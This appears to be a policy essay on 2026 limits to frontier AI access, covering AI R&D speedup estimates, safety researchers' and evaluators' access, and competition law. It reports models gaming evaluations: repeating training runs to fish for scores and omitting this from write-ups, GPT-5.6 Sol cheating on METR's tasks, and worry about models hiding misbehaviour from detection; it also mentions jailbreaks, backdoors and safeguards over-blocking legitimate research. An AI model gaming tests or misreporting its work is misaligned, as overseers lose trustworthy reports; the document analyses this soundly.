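Anthropic reported that more than 80% of the code it merged into production in May could be traced to Claude. That is probably a low estimate, because the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. But it doesn't measure how much faster the company works. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

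The eightfold figure is hard to interpret, as one commenter on Kwa's note explained. If coding used to take half of engineers' time, and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, output could at most have doubled. So that figure probably includes code that engineers wouldn't have bothered to write before. Anthropic's examples include exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. These were useful, but the engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, and without Claude nobody would have spent that long on them.

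Staff estimates have other problems. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar, earlier Anthropic survey, it found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the company's overall risk. People may also confuse finishing tasks faster with producing more of value, a distinction METR built into its own survey.

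Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August. That figure is the wrong value for *p* in the formula, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead. Epoch AI has begun a more direct approach, dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

AI looks much less impressive when it has to do a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new post-training technique. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a technique human researchers had recently published in a paper neither model had seen.

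Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned it only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left it out. Having the right idea wasn't enough, since two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still couldn't fully match the human technique.

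Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result in July. They gave agents six days and the central questions of two unpublished papers. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents were bad at abandoning failed approaches and at judging what was good enough to publish.

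These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Most of Anthropic's figures describe Claude working with people who choose the goal and catch mistakes, while Epoch and Kirgis measured what agents achieve without such help. The results also depend on the kind of task. Since May 2025, Anthropic has given each new model the same task of speeding up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster and Mythos Preview about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. An agent can try thousands of changes to such code and keep whatever works. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, points out that most tests that suggest AI is close to automating AI research use tasks like this, where success is easy to verify.

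A research-use cap takes the newest assistant away from researchers who would otherwise use it. Anthropic's figures, despite their flaws, are therefore more relevant for estimating how much the cap would slow capability progress. Epoch's test mainly shows that *p* is still well below 1.

### Working back from overall progress

Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve instead of looking at individual tasks. METR used this approach to estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide uncertainty range, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. As late as August, Anthropic didn't believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

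Outsiders can't properly check the doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and did not accelerate lastingly.

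If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability depends on computing power for training as well as on better algorithms, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that labour has to become about ten times as productive. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but it is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

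On the same assumptions, using an older model that made labour only four times as productive would slow the improvement of algorithms by 37%. Overall progress would slow by less, roughly 30%, because computing power for training would keep growing as before. Cutting research computing from 64% of a company's chips to 15%, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would roughly halve the pace at which algorithms improve, even if researchers kept their best model.

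### How far behind the permitted models would be

Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Before then, it rose by 6 points a year. At the newer rate, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the best, and a model 60 to 90 days old is 2 to 3.5 points behind. Anthropic's 14-day wait corresponds to about half a point, which is much less than the uncertainty in any single score.

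Ten points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). The gap would have been wider at the end of 2026 because Fable 5.2 scored above the trend. Its score of 174 is about 15 points higher than that of the best public model in early March. Under a nine-month cap, Anthropic would have fallen back slightly less far than that, because it could have used Mythos Preview, which wasn't public.

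These points measure how old the tools are, not how much progress is lost. Anthropic's researchers would still be trying to improve on Fable 5.2 and would still have all the methods they used to build it, but they would be working with an older AI assistant.

METR's pilot offers a rough way to convert a gap in ECI scores into a difference in speed. Its two models, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, are 7.5 points apart on the ECI. If every 7.5 points makes AI 1.8 times faster at the work it can speed up, and the best model works ten times faster than people, then a nine-month-old model would work about 4.4 times faster than people, close to the 4 in the table. A model 60 to 90 days old would work about 8 times faster. With the simple formula, a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow research by 2–3% if AI can speed up half of it, and by 9–13% if AI can speed up 90%.

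This relies heavily on one small experiment. Capability also rises in jumps as new models are released, so the progress lost to a delay depends on which releases fall within it. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, although Anthropic released them only about two months apart.

If the whole ECI trend slowed in proportion to research, the nine-month cap would reduce progress in its first year by 2 points with the 12% slowdown and 6 points with the 42% slowdown. The actual reduction should be somewhat smaller, because part of the trend comes from larger training runs, which the cap doesn't limit.

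### Benefits that arrive later

Slower progress also delays whatever people would have done with better models. Amodei wants AI to advance more slowly even though he thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

If research slowed by 12% for two years, the frontier would end up about three months behind where it would have been. If it slowed by 42%, the frontier would be about ten months behind. A drug that depended on the newest AI might arrive about that much later, which would matter enormously to people with the disease. But many steps between a discovery and a treatment don't depend on the newest AI. Anthropic concedes, for example, that more intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use.

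Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects more than capability will. Project Glasswing supports their argument. Within weeks, Mythos Preview had found so many software flaws that fixing them became the bottleneck, and a model better at finding flaws would not have helped much with that. The argument is less convincing where the model's output is most of the benefit, as with a mathematical proof.

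If this is right, a few months' delay at the frontier does less harm than it seems, because most hospitals and companies are still learning to use the models they have. By the same reasoning, access limits look more harmful, because they keep people from using and adapting to models that already exist.

### Who pays, and when

| Limit | People using AI now | People who would use later models |
|---|---|---|
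| Blocked uses or users | Lose some work or get a weaker model | Little direct effect, unless the block slows other developers |
| Delayed public release | Wait for a model that already exists | Little effect, since research continues |
| Research-use cap | Keep every model on sale | Wait longer for each new one |
| Compute floor for customers | Get more capacity, probably at lower prices | Wait longer for each new model |
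| Pause | Get more capacity | Wait at least as long as the pause lasts |

How much present users lose depends on the next-best model they can get. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that on June 26 neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was open to the public. But people could still use GPT-5.5 Pro, which Epoch AI rates less than one point below Fable 5. Users therefore lost very little for general work, though a company that had built its product around Fable had to find a replacement overnight.

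Blocks on particular uses can also leave people with a weaker model. When Fable 5.2 declines a request about frontier development, it passes it to Opus 5, an older model that scores about 12 points lower. That is a bigger drop than the nine-month cap would normally impose on Anthropic's own researchers. Biologists whose requests trigger a block also get Opus 5 unless Anthropic has verified them, so an access limit can delay medical research too.

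AI companies lose revenue under either kind of limit, but a short ban on one model probably costs them less than a long delay to the next. According to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May. At that rate, losing every sale during the 18 days of export controls would have cost about $2.3 billion. The real loss was surely much smaller, because Anthropic's other models stayed on sale and many customers preferred cheaper ones anyway.

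New models can bring in far more than that. By late August, OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, and the Financial Times attributed much of the rise to the launch of GPT-5.6. A research-use cap would delay this kind of revenue. A company might still earn most of it later if its competitors also had to wait, but if it waited alone, it could lose customers to them for good.

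## What the limits cost and give safety research

Safety researchers may need a new AI model to study, for example to find out whether it deceives people or hides its abilities, or to work with, by having it write code, run experiments and analyse results. One reader of *Model access for third-parties*, the essay on safety groups outside the AI companies, pointed out that these two uses need different kinds of access. The ordinary version of a model is usually good enough for work. To study a model, researchers may also want to train it further, inspect its internal workings, or write the start of its answer and see how it continues.

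The table shows how each limit would affect these needs if the research-use cap applies only to the frontier companies, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

| Limit | Safety staff at a leading company | Safety researchers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on particular uses | Little effect, unless the company also blocks its staff | Can't properly test the blocked abilities, and do blocked work with an older model |
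| Delayed public release | Can study and use the model early | Can do neither without an invitation |
| Nine-month research-use cap, no exemptions | Can experiment on the newest model but can't use it as labour | Can study and use whatever is on sale |
| Compute floors, including one for safety | Keep the newest model and get a guaranteed share of chips | May receive donated computing power |
| Pause with every chip serving customers | Have no chips for either need | Can study and use existing models |

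Under the nine-month cap, a small nonprofit could work with the newest public model even though the safety team at the company that built it could not. The cap would also hinder testing, because to find out whether a model can automate AI research, a company has to let it do some, which the cap forbids.

### What researchers ran into in 2026

While Anthropic's limit on frontier development was hidden, it harmed safety researchers mainly by creating uncertainty. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the limit. Work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) or on safer training methods looks a lot like ordinary model development. The friends therefore hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Anthropic expected the limit to affect 0.03% of traffic, but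 that figure doesn't count people who avoided the model.

Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI, objected that evaluators could not tell a failure of the model from an intervention by Anthropic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read their agents' records to learn why the agents had failed. They found that the agents gave up on good ideas after tiny experiments and answered criticism by adding caveats. The team used Claude Opus 4.8 and planned to repeat the test with Fable 5. If Anthropic had still been secretly weakening Fable's answers, the same behaviour might have revealed nothing about the model.

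As a remedy, Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* suggests that companies guarantee how they run a model as seriously as they specify how it should behave. Anthropic partly did this by switching to a visible fallback. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, shows that evaluators still had trouble. On one test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, and evaluators had to search a separate Claude Code log to find the change of model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Most of these blocks came from the biology and cybersecurity filters, so they don't show how much the frontier-development safeguard distorted results.

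Outside safety groups met refusals in their daily work too. In late June, *Model access for third-parties* reported seeing no complaints about this from safety researchers, but several then complained in the comments. Someone at the safety lab Redwood Research said cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for its work on controlling untrustworthy AI, even with Opus 4.8. A Forethought researcher who had used Fable for about five days was blocked "reasonably often" while reviewing documents and thinking through strategy. Another commenter gave up on using Fable to pretrain tiny experimental models. But another had put about two million tokens of similar work through Fable without trouble, so the blocks were hard to predict.

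*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the models' system card, offers a fair defence of Anthropic. It found that the safeguards interrupted around 5% of ordinary queries, and argued that the realistic alternative to a restricted Fable was using Opus 4.8 all the time. That is a good reason for a safety researcher who wants help with code to accept the restriction, but it doesn't help much with studying the model, because the blocked 5% may involve the abilities the researcher most needs to measure.

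### Who gets to look inside

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems if a company gives them special access, but companies have done this unevenly. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering (METR, 2026). Commenters on the model-access essay compared this with access to Fable 5. One reported that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without the strict classifiers for AI research. A METR employee wrote that always working under those safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring AI research ability, but said METR had made no public statement about its access to Fable.

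Some readers defended METR's silence, arguing that a company might be less generous if every favour brought requests from other groups. Others thought it absurd for evaluators to make that argument on a company's behalf. The critics have the better case, because the public can't judge what evaluators' tests are worth if the evaluators can't say which version of a model they get.

Even with access to a model without safeguards, researchers may still be unable to measure its abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure it reliably. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was counted. METR also warned that a later model that appeared to behave better might only have learned to avoid detection, and that checking this would require deep access to a company's internal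 systems.

Anthropic began giving METR something closer to that in October. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own.

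Even a single organisation can get unequal access, as METR did when it reviewed two sections of the same Anthropic risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it didn't ask for any redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also saw extensive private data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Even then, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

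The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reportedly lost some of its access to models in the same period. In 2025, Anthropic had given it models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and used its findings to improve the safeguards. But the company reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before the model's September launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

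OpenAI left a similar gap in the testing of GPT-5.5 in April. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported.

In each of these cases, a company, sometimes under government pressure, decided who could examine its models and how closely. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organisation takes no payment for its assessments, but it uses access and tokens that companies provide for its research and engineering. That gives a company some leverage over its evaluators, even if the company never uses that leverage.

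Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives another reason not to leave the work to a few trusted evaluators. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so two competent evaluators could disagree about the same evidence. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence as well as the evaluators' conclusions. Companies and evaluators will first have to agree on what can be made public, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment suggest that this will be hard.

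### The model access gap

The evaluators' problem is mainly about studying models. *Model access for third-parties* is mostly about labour. Its author defines a model access gap as the difference between the models that a frontier company's employees can use and those available to outside safety researchers, auditors and others trying to make AI go well. The essay lists five causes, starting with the one the author expects to matter most:

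- *Non-release.* The company never sells its best model, or offers it only to partners such as the military.
- *Deployment lag.* Staff get the model months before outsiders do.
- *Safeguards.* Outsiders get the model with blocks that don't apply to staff.
- *Cost and rate limits.* Outsiders can't afford to use the model as heavily as staff do.
- *Elicitation.* Staff can fine-tune a model or build special tools around it, and so get more out of it.

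The author thinks funding is one of the easier problems to solve. Philanthropists who expect to spend heavily on computing later could invest in it now, so that their funds would grow as prices rose. But funding wouldn't help researchers get models that aren't for sale. When the author was writing, government restrictions were keeping the newest models from the public, and the author saw perhaps a 10% chance that the generation then on sale would be the last sold to the public. That has not happened so far, as newer versions of both companies' models have gone on sale.

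The argument about delay relies on the AI Futures Project's projections of how much AI will speed up software research. If outsiders get access three months late, the projected speedup in June 2028 is 2.8 times for insiders and 2 times for outsiders, a 1.4-fold advantage. By February 2029, the speedups are 84 times and 9 times, and the advantage is about ninefold. This is why the author thinks equal access might do more good than a tenfold increase in the staff of outside organisations.

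These are projections from a model of AI progress, and the author expects them to overstate the gap, because much outside work benefits less from AI than software research does. The overstatement could be large. Suppose the February 2029 figures apply to only half of a safety group's work, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Under the simple speed-up formula for research, insiders would work 1.98 times as fast as without AI and outsiders 1.8 times, a difference of 10%. If the figures apply to 90% of the work, insiders would be about 1.8 times as fast as outsiders. So even under the projections with the largest gap, its size depends on how much of safety research AI can take over.

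A commenter added a good argument that doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Only one company will be in the lead when safety work matters most, so most safety researchers, including those at the other frontier companies, will probably be outside it. The leader might also restrict its best model to a small group of its own employees. A safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI today therefore has a selfish reason to want outsiders to have good access.

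### What safety research gains from a slower frontier

Slowing the leading developers gives researchers more time to study existing models. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026.

But a research-use cap also makes safety teams use older tools, which could cancel out the benefit. Suppose AI would reach some dangerous ability in 12 months at full speed. Suppose also, as in the earlier estimates, that the nine-month cap slows research by 12% if AI can speed up half of it and by 42% if AI can speed up 90% of it. The last column of the table shows how much safety work a company's staff would finish before AI reaches that ability, measured in months of work with the newest model.

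| Rule | Capabilities research AI can speed up | Safety research AI can speed up | Months until the dangerous ability | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Any share | Any share | 12 | 12 |
| Cap, safety exempt | 90% | Any share | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Cap, no exemption | 90% | 90% | 20.5 | 12 |
| Cap, no exemption | 90% | 50% | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| Cap, no exemption | 50% | 90% | 13.6 | 8 |

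If both kinds of research depend equally on AI, a cap without exemptions gains eight and a half months but no extra safety work. If safety research depends on AI more, the cap leaves the company less prepared than before. The result would be slightly worse than the table shows, because growth in computing power would bring the dangerous ability closer even while research slowed. But the extra time would fully benefit outside researchers whom the cap doesn't bind, and work that takes a fixed amount of time whatever tools people use, such as passing a law.

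There is little evidence on which row is closest to reality. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions, including a safety question from the UK AI Security Institute about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The agent working on it ran hundreds of experiments and produced one potentially interesting result, that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misaligned more broadly. But its main argument was poor, and the institute's reviewer found some of its choices "bizarre". When the team repeated one of its two experiments with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared, so changing the model did not fix the poor judgement.

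That suggests AI speeds up safety research less than capabilities research, where success is often easier to measure. If so, the fourth row is the most realistic, and safety research would gain from a cap even without an exemption. But one safety question is weak evidence, and the balance could change as models improve. An exemption would remove that risk, as long as companies couldn't use it to continue capabilities research.

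### Telling safety and capabilities research apart

Sorting research by its subject doesn't work well. Fable's classifiers blocked some work on tiny models that had no plausible connection to a frontier training run. Exempting a subject can also cover opposite uses of the same technique. A steering vector is an adjustment to a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour. Researchers have used one to switch off a hidden back door in a model, but Anthropic also listed steering vectors among the methods it might use to secretly weaken Fable's answers, so a rule that exempted steering research would cover both.

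Most projects mix safety and capabilities research. As an alternative to making companies publish their safety research, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors check that the work really concerns safety, then estimate how much the company would gain by using any discoveries in its frontier models. The government would adjust the required amount of safety research to account for that gain.

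Under the group's compute floors, a company's effective capabilities research would double if just one-fifth of its safety work also advanced capabilities.

Testing and monitoring are much easier to classify. Running a fixed set of tests on a finished model, or watching AI agents for misbehaviour, doesn't change the model's weights or produce a new way to train one, so an exemption for this work seems workable. A general exemption for "safety research" would be far easier to abuse, especially for research on training methods. It would probably be most sensible to exempt testing and monitoring outright, and to allow AI-assisted work on training only if the company publishes it.

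Publication makes experiments less realistic and does not help outsiders who need to examine the newest model. Donating computing power to nonprofits for safety research would give them more chips, but they would still depend on the company for access to its models.

### Vetted access and small open models

A verification programme for safety researchers would serve both needs. Anthropic already has such programmes for cybersecurity and biology. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* noted that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says evaluators should get versions with minimal safeguards. That provision covers testing a model, but not using it to speed up other research.

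Companies may worry that outsiders will leak secrets or misuse the models. One commenter thought the added risk would be small if a company admitted one outsider for every five employees with the same access. Companies also have their own reasons to build secure fine-tuning systems, since they can't fully trust every employee. It may be harder to predict what companies will require of outsiders. The essay's author had expected security to be the main hurdle, but Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners for their role in critical software, and soon afterwards nationality mattered more than security or that role.

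A company that runs the programme chooses its own examiners and could favour friendly ones. An independent body could choose them instead, but it would need a legal right to demand access from the company.

To get around this, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also release a small open-weight "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the original, use the same data and a similar design, and learn partly from the original's outputs. Anyone could then examine its internals without asking permission. *Position* estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training the frontier model.

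The proposal depends on whether findings about a small model also apply to a large one. In one cited experiment, researchers trained a back door into a model with half a billion parameters and found a steering vector that suppressed it. They then adapted the vector to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the back door's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. Another team transferred steering vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

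These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. A small model may also lack the abilities that make the large one dangerous, such as recognising a test and behaving well until it is over. Researchers could develop methods cheaply on analogs but would still have to check them on the frontier model.

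Analogs would do little to meet the other need, because models that small would be poor research assistants. The rule would also cover only released models, so it would reveal nothing about those a company keeps for its own research. Legislators could close that gap by counting the deadline from when staff first use a model, though rivals would then get an early look at its design.

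## Competitive fairness and competition law

AI companies and their critics both call limits on AI unfair, but they often mean different things. Some want the same rules for every company. Others think the most powerful companies should face stricter rules, because they can do the most harm and can best afford precautions. A fair limit might also be one that lets new companies reach the frontier, however it treats the companies already there.

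| Limit | Same rule for all | Heavier duty on the most powerful | Open route for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable's block on outsiders' frontier work | No, Anthropic's staff are exempt | No, the burden falls on weaker developers | No |
| Howard's rule against the top company using its best model for research | Only in that any company could come top | Yes | Yes |
| Nine-month cap on every frontier company | Yes | Partly, since the leader's newest model helped it most | Yes, until the newcomer reaches the frontier |
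| Same percentage limit on research computing | Yes | No | Yes, if small developers are exempt |

Fable's block fails all three standards. The percentage limit treats companies identically but leaves their ranking unchanged, so equal treatment alone does little about the concentration of power. Someone worried about one company dominating the rest should care more about the other two standards.

### Safety rules that suit their sponsors

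Many critics suspect the leading companies of trying to stop others from catching up. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Fable 5's safeguards showed Anthropic's intention to "protect, or entrench" its lead. Lambert could no longer trust the best available model to help build open models. Few people do this work, but Lambert considers them crucial to safety because they spread understanding of AI beyond a handful of companies.

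Fable's block partly enforces a ban that was already in Anthropic's contracts. OpenAI's terms have also long forbidden customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. These terms are easy to defend in principle, since few suppliers want to help build their own replacement. But Anthropic's ban covers any competing product, and the company keeps entering new markets. A customer whose product is allowed today could break the terms next year just because Anthropic has launched something similar.

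When Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, OpenAI could manage without it, but a start-up might have had no comparable alternative. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests barring companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose models) from related markets. That would remove much of the conflict between supplier and customer, but it would also stop those companies from selling products that people might prefer.

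Other critics object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf calls Amodei's September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", because it would make every company adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf thinks bank supervisors can do similar work only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

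Sacks also attacks the plan, but he wants to rely mostly on product liability, whereas Karpf wants the government to regulate AI companies without letting them write the rules. Constantin reported that in September Sacks told the companies to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Axios reported in December that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry steers the officials who are supposed to control it.

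A proposal can be right even if it benefits its sponsor. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a law requiring safeguards would be justified even if it favoured the company that already had them. Rejecting every rule that suits a careful company would also discourage companies from taking precautions early. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, so the dispute is more about effects than motives.

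A better test is whom a rule binds and how much it adds to what each company already does. Fable's block doesn't restrict Anthropic's own research, so the ladder complaint against it is strong. The complaint is weaker against the waiting period, which would keep each new model from Anthropic's researchers for two or three months. Mandatory audits fall in between, because they bind Anthropic but require less new work from it than from a rival that has to start from nothing. Karpf also warned that Anthropic would revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. That is a good objection to a voluntary promise but a weaker one to the binding law that Amodei requested in November.

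### Does a cap on the leader punish success?

Howard's rule is open to the opposite complaint, that a company would work hard to build the best model and then lose the use of it. This could seriously discourage investment. Suppose that moving from second place to first costs a company $8 billion and brings in an extra $3 billion a year for as long as it stays ahead. If the lead lasts four years, the company earns $12 billion and the investment pays off. Under Howard's rule, the follower in the earlier two-company example catches up after two and a half years. The company then earns only $7.5 billion from its lead, so it is better off staying second, and everyone else goes without the better model.

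In practice, the effect is probably smaller. Leads have usually been short, yet companies have kept investing enormous sums, and they seem willing to do so just to stay competitive. The leader could also keep selling its best model. Some investors may be hoping for a much longer lead than any company has had so far, but any limit on the concentration of power would disappoint them.

Howard's rule would also reward companies for hiding how good their models are. Legislators could avoid this by basing the heavier duty on size, as SB 27 does with its spending threshold. Spending is harder to disguise than a test score, and it doesn't change with every release. But size is a crude measure of capability. A rich company with mediocre models would face the same duty as the leader, while a small company with a dangerous model might escape it.

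### Duties that dominant companies already have

Under Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, and it may even have to deal with a rival, though the test for this is demanding. In *Bronner* (1998), a case about newspaper delivery, the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to deal is an abuse only if the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the rival, has no objective justification, and concerns something the rival can't do without.

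In 2025 the court made this easier in cases involving some digital platforms. Google had kept a car-charging app off Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. The court held that if a dominant company builds a platform for others to use, shutting out an app can be an abuse even if the app could survive elsewhere. The company may still refuse for a good reason, such as security.

The EU also has a law that works in advance, the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. For instance, a gatekeeper may not use its business customers' private data to compete with them. That rule would be useful to anyone who sends research code to an AI company. The Act's original list of services has no separate category for AI models, although some European officials want to extend the Act to AI. *Antitrust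 at a Crossroads*, from the technology trade group ACT, argues that such one-size-fits-all rules discourage innovation and would drive talent and money elsewhere.

American law leaves even a monopolist mostly free to choose its customers. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a ski company that stopped selling a joint ticket with a smaller rival and gave up sales to do so. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court placed that case near the outer limit of antitrust liability. It said it had never recognised a general duty to share "essential facilities", and worried that forced sharing would weaken both sides' incentive to invest.

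Congress can still create such a duty by statute. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) notes that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to open phone markets in which incumbents controlled facilities that newcomers needed. It recommends that AI rules focus on how a technology's owners behave, because the technology itself changes too fast.

This law probably doesn't give a start-up the right to use Fable for frontier research today. The start-up would first have to show that Anthropic was dominant, which would be hard because several companies have models of similar quality. "We're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs," a White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, said in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access looks a little like the ski case, but Anthropic was not a monopolist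 and had a contractual reason for the withdrawal.

These duties may come too late, because they begin only once a company is dominant, and a company whose AI builds its successors might become impossible to catch before a court had ruled. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) give a similar reason for setting rules in advance. They find that several layers of the AI industry are already highly concentrated and expect such rules to work better than later lawsuits. A modest rule of this kind would give rivals a right of access only if one company's lead passed a set size. Companies would have no duty to share while the race stayed close, but measuring the lead would require tests of unreleased models.

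### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright (*per se*), including agreements between competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

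The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it is fairly safe. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. The terms that would make a pact work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

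Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company that relied on this would risk triple damages.

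Legal suspicion of private pacts to slow AI development is consistent with the concern about concentration of power. Slowing all developers equally keeps the leader ahead, so such a pact would protect the leader from competition whether or not anyone intended that.

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). They don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

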